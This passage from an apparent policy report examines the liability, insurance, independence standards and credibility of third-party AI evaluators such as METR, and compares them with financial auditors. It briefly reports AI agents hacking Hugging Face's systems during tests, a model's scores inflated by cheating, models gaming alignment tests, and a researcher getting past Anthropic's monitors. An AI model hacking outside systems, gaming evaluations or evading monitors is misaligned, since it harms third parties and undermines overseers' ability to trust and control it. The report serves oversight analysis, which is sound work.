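Anthropic wrote that either partner could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connection or watching the tests more closely. It said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but a court could divide the blame differently. The affected organizations could sue both companies. If they proved $2 million of losses and a court found the evaluator 40% responsible, its share would be $800,000. In some American states they could collect the whole sum from either company, which would then have to recover the other's share.

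Criminal charges are less likely. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and Johnson found no sign that anyone at the developers had directed their agents to hack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on the current CFAA for these cases. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thought surprise was a good excuse only the first time. An evaluator that now runs a hacking test without checking whether the test is connected to the internet would have trouble claiming that the result was unforeseeable.

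A California civil law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law probably covers evaluators, because running a model in a test is using it and retraining a model is modifying it. It removes only that defence, and the claimant still has to prove their case.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The nonprofit named both OpenAI's company and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, as defendants. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, and the court may question whether the plaintiff can sue at all, because OpenAI's agents did not attack its computers.

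Congress could also widen the criminal law. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. That phrase could cover evaluators as well as developers unless the final text exempts careful testing.

### Who pays under each form

| Legal form | Who normally pays | When individuals may have to pay |
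|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) corporation | The organization | If they caused the harm themselves; volunteers have some protection |
| UK charity, incorporated | The charity | If they caused the harm themselves or broke their duties as trustees |
| UK charity, unincorporated | The trustees, who can reclaim the money from the charity | If the charity's assets run out, or the trustees acted improperly |
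| ETS with legal personality | The organization | If they caused the harm themselves or broke their duties as directors |
| ETS without legal personality | The association's common fund | If they acted in its name |
| Public body | The state or the EU | Rarely |
| PBC | The company | If they caused the harm themselves; shareholders otherwise lose only their investment |

Limited liability protects people from an organization's debts, but not from claims over their own wrongdoing. A researcher who breaks into a company's server can be personally liable whether they work for a charity or a PBC, although the claimant will usually prefer to sue the employer because it has more money.

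An incorporated British charity is a legal person and signs its own contracts, but a charitable trust or unincorporated association is not, so its trustees sign personally and then reclaim what they properly spend. If the hypothetical evaluator had £4 million and lost a £7 million lawsuit, the trustees of an unincorporated charity could owe the missing £3 million themselves. If the charity were incorporated, it would become insolvent and the claimant would normally bear the shortfall. A court or the Charity Commission can excuse trustees who acted honestly and reasonably from liability for breaking their duties, but not from debts to outsiders. An evaluator of any size should therefore incorporate.

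A trading subsidiary gives a charity further protection. If the subsidiary signs the developer's contract and runs the test with its own staff, a claimant normally cannot reach the charity's assets. If the charity's staff run the test, the claimant may be able to sue the charity directly.

Most American nonprofit evaluators incorporate, though they can also form trusts or unincorporated associations. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also protects a nonprofit's unpaid volunteers, including unpaid directors, from liability for ordinary carelessness. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or crimes, and anyone who receives more than $500 a year in place of expenses loses its protection. The Act therefore does not protect a salaried chief executive who sits on the board. It also does not protect the organization itself.

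A few American states limit the damages a charity has to pay. Massachusetts generally caps them at $20,000 when the harm comes from the charity's charitable work, but the cap doesn't cover activities that are mainly commercial. It could therefore apply to a donor-funded test that hurt somebody, but probably not to a confidential test for a developer. California, where METR is based, has no such cap.

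In Italy, the most important question is whether an ETS has legal personality. To obtain it through the Third Sector register, an association needs at least €15,000 in assets and a foundation needs at least €30,000. A notary checks that the body meets the legal requirements, including this minimum. If losses reduce the assets to more than a third below the minimum, the board must promptly restore them, or the body must convert, merge or dissolve.

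If an association has no legal personality, creditors can claim from its common fund and from the people who acted in its name. A director who signed a €3 million contract with a developer could be personally liable if the association failed to perform it, while a member who took no part would not be. For an evaluator with a budget of €10 million, €15,000 is a cheap way to avoid this personal liability.

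### Suing a public testing body

Governments decide when people may sue them. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it bars most claims over decisions that involve policy judgment. It also bars claims for defamation and misrepresentation, so a company that lost money because CAISI wrongly called a model safe would probably have no claim.

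A claim is stronger if the agency skipped a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials had no discretion to ignore those rules. CAISI's voluntary tests follow few binding rules, so CAISI has more protection than an agency with detailed legal duties.

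In Britain the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for its staff's wrongdoing, much as they could sue a private employer. But English courts rarely hold a public body liable merely because it failed to protect someone from harm by a third party. If the AI Security Institute missed a model's dangerous ability, someone harmed as a result would struggle to win a claim against it. A hospital whose network the institute damaged during a test would have a much stronger claim.

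Claims against the EU AI Office go to the EU courts. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a direct link between the breach and the damage. In the leading case, Bergaderm, a French maker of sun oil, went into liquidation after the Commission restricted an ingredient because of a suspected cancer risk. The company lost its claim for compensation in 2000.

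Officials in all three systems rarely pay damages themselves. American federal employees, for example, are immune from most negligence suits over their official work. A private evaluator working for a government does not automatically share this protection, so it should ask for an indemnity in its contract.

### Defence costs, insurance and indemnities

Limited liability does not cover an evaluator's legal fees. Spending $1.5 million to defend a lawsuit would use 15% of the hypothetical evaluator's annual budget, even if it won. American courts usually make each side pay its own legal costs, although many states let defendants recover them after a baseless lawsuit over their speech. English and Italian courts normally order the loser to pay the winner's costs, but the winner rarely recovers all of them. A developer with billions in revenue could therefore harm an evaluator financially by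 suing, even if its claim was weak.

An evaluator needs several kinds of insurance. Professional liability insurance covers careless testing and advice, and cyber insurance covers the cost of a data breach. General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to property. Directors' insurance pays for claims against the people who run the organization. UK charities may buy it for their trustees, but it may not cover fines or conduct that the trustees knew was against the charity's interests.

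An evaluator should check what its insurance excludes. Policies generally do not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Defence costs also often count towards the policy's limit. In that case, an evaluator with $5 million of cover, $1.5 million in defence costs and a $6 million judgment against it would have to pay $2.5 million itself.

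An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover someone else's losses, can fill part of the gap. For the developer's test, the evaluator could ask the developer to pay outsiders' claims that result from following the developer's instructions, and could limit its own liability to the 3 million fee. In return, the developer will probably want an indemnity against leaks of its secrets. A charity's board would find it hard to justify an unlimited one, because a single mistake could use up money that donors gave for research.

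A developer that pays for an evaluator's legal defence may also want to control it. The developer could then settle a case by agreeing that the evaluator will withdraw a finding, so the evaluator should keep the right to refuse any settlement that changes what it has published.

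## What makes an evaluation credible?

An evaluation is credible if competent people saw enough of the model or the company, had nothing to gain from a particular result, and could publish what they found without losing their funding. If it is meant as oversight, someone must also have a duty to act on the result. Legal form mainly affects who can profit from an evaluator's work, while contracts and statutes determine most of the other conditions.

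| Part of credibility | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|
| Competence | Could the method have found the problem, and did the testers check for misleading scores? |
| Sufficient access | Did the testers see the right version of the model, the relevant records and the staff who know them? |
| Freedom from interest | Could the evaluator, its staff, their families or its funders gain or lose from the result? |
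| Control over publication | Who could change or remove a finding? |
| Continued funding | What would the evaluator lose after a bad report? |
| A duty to act | Who has to do something if the result is bad? |

A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator takes the developer's 3 million, assigns excellent testers and sees every record it asks for, but the developer may remove any finding it dislikes. The developer would learn a great deal from the test but would control what the public learned from it.

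### Can anyone measure the risk?

Competent evaluators need more than engineering skill, because a score can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes the model achieved by cheating. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the smaller budget would have understated the model's ability.

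OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This is sensible because customers use the same tool, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the method.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" when the risk is that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. If Cotra is right, even a fully independent evaluator can offer only an informed opinion on this risk, and readers need to see the evidence behind that opinion.

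In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. The guide recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and then check that the chosen questions measure it. They should also record every change they make to the test.

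The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most questions about AI agents to other guides. These topics are the main concerns of METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, so the guidance is more useful to new evaluators than to those three. It covers technique and sets no conditions on an evaluator's independence or legal form.

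### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own standard for independence, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all members of the forum, have used the standard.

SecureBio groups the requirements under five headings and describes how it meets them:

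- Access: SecureBio asks for versions of the model with and without safeguards, and reports publicly if its access was insufficient.
- Conflicts of interest: no developer may control SecureBio's work, and SecureBio discloses whether it received funding.
- Autonomy: SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions.
- Transparency: it publishes which tests it ran, with what settings and results.
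- Sensitive information: it withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but a developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the conflict-of-interest rules have many gaps. The question in AEF-1 is whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

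Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team for the November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was no. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not include this.

The standard also bars an evaluator from being controlled by the developer it is evaluating, but not by that developer's competitors. Goodfire, which is helping to assess OpenAI's models, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

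Other gaps concern relatives, donors and future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes funding from his father's charity while his father invests in the developer, and gets a job offer during the test. No specific question on the checklist covers any of this.

The criticism is mostly persuasive, though AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would read it broadly. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own published disclosures. The forum could fix much of the problem by adding questions about the past four years, job talks, close relatives and funders' investments. But almost every private evaluator also hopes the developer will invite it back, and no questionnaire can remove that conflict of interest.

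### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed an open letter on 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. Most of the arrangements that followed meet only some of them.

| Condition | How the arrangements of 2026 compare |
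|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: no developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to the result | METR appears to meet this. Accenture does not, because it does a lot of other business with Anthropic |
| Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
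| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and developers may redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons | METR's employee-like access at Anthropic comes close. METR's study of research speed fell well short |
| Developers do not retaliate, and evaluators can count on funding after an unflattering report | Some developers have promised not to sue. No developer-backed fund exists yet |
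| Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work | METR at Anthropic comes close. Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI have less |

METR had started its study of research speed before the letter appeared, so the signatories' conditions could not have shaped its terms.

None of the conditions refers to legal form. A company could satisfy all five if it had no other business with the developer, and a charity would fail the first if the developer appointed its board. The signatories include the heads of both nonprofits and public benefit corporations (PBCs). But the ban on other significant business would affect companies more in practice. Apollo Research, for example, could not meet this condition as a developer's embedded evaluator if it also sold that developer its monitoring tool on a large scale.

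### The four AI Assurance Levels

A given level of access justifies more confidence in some claims than in others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
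| AAL-2 | The risks of the company as a whole, with more non-public evidence and less trust in its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the company that rest on still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) is near the bottom of the scale. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and added a few of its own tests over ten business days. It might not have noticed if Anthropic had given it false scores. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text.

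METR can probably examine more in its later work inside Anthropic, since its staff can question employees and use internal tools. That would bring the work closer to AAL-2, but METR still could not rule out deception.

Of these standard-setters, only Brundage and colleagues discuss nonprofit and for-profit status directly, and they would allow both kinds of auditor. They rely on other safeguards: auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between the industry and auditing in either direction.

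They do specify a legal form for the body that would supervise the auditors. It would be a nonprofit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a related proposal for an institution that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that safety claims still depend on the companies' own tests or on outsiders the companies choose.

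### Can METR check Anthropic?

When Dario Amodei promised to embed outsiders in Anthropic, he named METR as an example and compared the idea to bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, for three main reasons.

METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

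METR is also small, with about 35 employees in September 2026, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic later gave employee-like access to six METR employees, about 17% of that staff. SE Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

And Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, as METR's staff know.

SE Gyges also questions METR's funding and the free tokens it gets from developers. A recent $10 million grant to METR came from a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits having no proof. These relationships are real, but they are weak evidence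 that anyone influenced METR's findings.

Curi reported two more ties in Axios. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

The objection about revocable access is correct, and METR could not fix it by changing its staff or policies. The objection about size holds for continuous supervision but is weaker for a single question, because a few people with good access can find serious faults. One METR researcher got past monitors at Anthropic in three weeks. The objection about personal ties is the hardest to weigh, because those ties could make an evaluator gentler but also help explain how METR's staff know enough to do the work.

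SE Gyges overstates the comparison with banks in one respect. Bank supervisors can fine a bank, remove its managers and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they do not send anyone to prison themselves.

### METR's replies

METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the Hugging Face investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say the research community has always been small and former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

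The reply about timing only partly resolves the concern. No public evidence establishes whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the seat during the investigation, but if they were, a strict conflict rule would have required the investigator to disclose those discussions.

METR has also been modest about its own role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". It later gave a similar warning about the GPT-5.6 Sol test. METR and SE Gyges mostly agree on this point, but the comparison with bank supervisors is exaggerated.

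METR refuses developers' money, but this doesn't address personal ties. It publishes disclosures with its reports so readers can see a possible bias, but disclosure doesn't remove the bias. METR could go further by keeping people off a developer's evaluation if they are discussing a job there or have a partner or close relative who works there. The field is so small, however, that these rules might exclude some of the best-qualified people.

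### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report

The best evidence of METR's independence is a review it published on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and framed in a way that could have affected the answers. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's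 release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a whole field.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to METR's review. METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes, but it kept its original review online and advised readers to use the original. The criticism would therefore remain public even if Anthropic corrected the text.

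All this makes it hard to believe that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. But fairly little was at stake in this criticism. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and the model had already been on sale for about three months, so the review could not delay its release.

A rough calculation shows how much the review should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that METR is independent or captured. An independent METR would publish this kind of criticism of a weak report 80% of the time. A captured one might still do so 40% of the time, since criticizing a survey makes it look independent at little cost. After reading the review, the reader should put the chance that METR is independent at:

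80% ÷ (80% + 40%) = 67%

If METR had instead told Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which a captured evaluator might do only 5% of the time, the probability that METR is independent would be 94%. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why criticism that costs a developer money is much stronger evidence of independence than criticism of the developer's reasoning.

So far, Anthropic has kept working with METR despite unfavorable reviews. After the May review, it gave METR more access in August and again in October. In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again, this time over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

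### How the law treats auditors and bank supervisors

Financial auditors and bank supervisors also examine powerful companies from the inside. They differ from AI evaluators mainly in that the law sets who may examine a company and what happens after a bad finding. The table uses American rules.

| | Auditor of a listed company | Examiner at a large national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
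| Is the examination compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The company's audit committee, from registered firms | The government | Anthropic and METR |
| Who pays? | The company | The bank, through compulsory fees to the regulator | METR's donors |
| What personal ties does the law forbid? | Shares in the company, and close relatives in certain financial jobs there | Gifts from the bank; senior examiners must wait a year before working for it | None specific to evaluators |
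| Who must act on a serious finding? | The company's board, and the auditor if the board does not | The regulator can order changes, although it has discretion | Nobody |
| What does the public see? | The auditor's opinion | Very little | METR's report, with redactions |

Auditing is a mixed precedent for letting developers pay their evaluators. Companies pay their auditors, as Apollo's customers pay Apollo, but the law limits what else auditors may sell them. American law bars auditors from providing bookkeeping and several other services to listed companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years. If a listed client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years in a row, EU law requires the auditor to raise this with the client's audit committee. The invented evaluator, which gets 23% of its income from the developer, would pass that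 threshold if the contract continued for three years.

The law on auditors also supports SE Gyges's point about friendships. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over two audit partners. One had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. No comparable rule applies to private AI evaluators, whether charities or companies.

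Financial auditors have better protection than AI evaluators when they report bad news. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over accounting. The auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with that description. In METR's pilot with four developers, by contrast, a company could have left without anyone outside knowing. Requiring developers to announce when an evaluation ends early, and why, would be a small burden and would make it much harder to retaliate quietly against an evaluator.

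The law also specifies whom an auditor must tell about a serious finding. If an auditor discovers a significant illegal act and the company's managers do not deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its report, whether or not it resigns. If an AI evaluator found a dangerous model, usually only its contract would determine whom it could warn.

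Auditing standards also separate the person who measures something from the person who checks the measurement. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes these roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims outside ordinary financial accounts. In the May review, Anthropic made the measurements and METR checked them. When METR tests a model itself, usually no one repeats its measurements. A check by someone else would have been useful for METR's uncertain estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

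Compulsory rules do not guarantee that auditors will do good work or that supervisors will use their powers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

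The evaluators in these systems have different legal forms, but they all get their authority from statute. Accounting firms are businesses, national bank examiners work for the government, and the PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, although the SEC oversees it.

### How the five forms score

The table rates only the effect of the legal form. An evaluator can do better or worse than its rating, depending on its contracts and policies. The table treats money and personal ties separately because the law does.

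| Part of credibility | 501(c)(3) | UK charity | ETS | Public body | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No effect | No effect | Slightly hurts | Mixed | Helps |
| Sufficient access | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps in the EU | No effect |
| Freedom from financial interest | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Hurts |
| Freedom from personal ties | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |
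| Control over publication | Slightly helps | Slightly helps | Slightly helps | Mixed | No effect |
| Continued funding after bad news | Slightly helps | Slightly helps | Slightly helps | Mixed | Slightly hurts |
| A duty to act on the result | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps in the EU | No effect |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can build competence by offering shares to attract scarce researchers. Italy's pay limit makes recruitment harder for a third-sector entity (ETS), though less so where the exception for specialist skills applies. Public bodies have access to classified information but pay less. The evidence for these ratings is indirect, because nobody has compared the quality of similar tests by evaluators with different legal forms.

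Only the EU AI Office has a clear advantage on access and the duty to act, because of its compulsory powers. Even so, "Helps" is a generous rating, since the office has not yet announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine.

Charities score well on financial interest because nobody can own their profits, whereas the shareholders of a public benefit corporation may gain directly if it pleases its customers. The charities' advantage is modest, because they can still depend on fees or on a donor with shares in a developer.

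Public bodies have the clearest advantage in dealing with testers' personal ties. In the United States, it is a crime for a federal employee to knowingly take part in a matter that affects the financial interests of a company with which the employee is negotiating a job. A CAISI tester negotiating a job with Anthropic would therefore have to stay out of any test of Anthropic's models. METR could adopt the same rule, but no law requires it to. Charity law mostly covers deals that benefit a charity's directors or their relatives, and would seldom apply to a tester's friendships.

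A charity's duty to make useful research public gives it a reason to refuse a contract that would suppress all its findings, but that duty does not prevent heavy redactions, as METR's November report shows. Public bodies must answer freedom-of-information requests but can still keep a great deal secret.

Tax relief on donations makes it easier for charities to replace a developer's money. A public benefit corporation may depend more on customers, though a rich investor could support it through a bad year. A public body does not need developers' fees, but ministers can cut its budget. These comparisons are untested, because no evaluator is known to have published what happened to its income after it advised a developer against releasing a model.

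The scores for UK charities and ETSs are based entirely on the law, since none of the evaluators compared here has either form. OpenAI's embedded assessments will provide some evidence on the American forms, because they involve two 501(c)(3)s and a PBC. But the three evaluators have different tasks and access, so a harsher report from one of them would prove little about legal form. A better experiment would give a charity and a company the same model, records and publication terms, and have both register their methods in advance. It would also need a public list of every evaluation a developer started, including those it ended early, because the reports a developer stopped are most likely to show whether an evaluator was free to criticize the developer.
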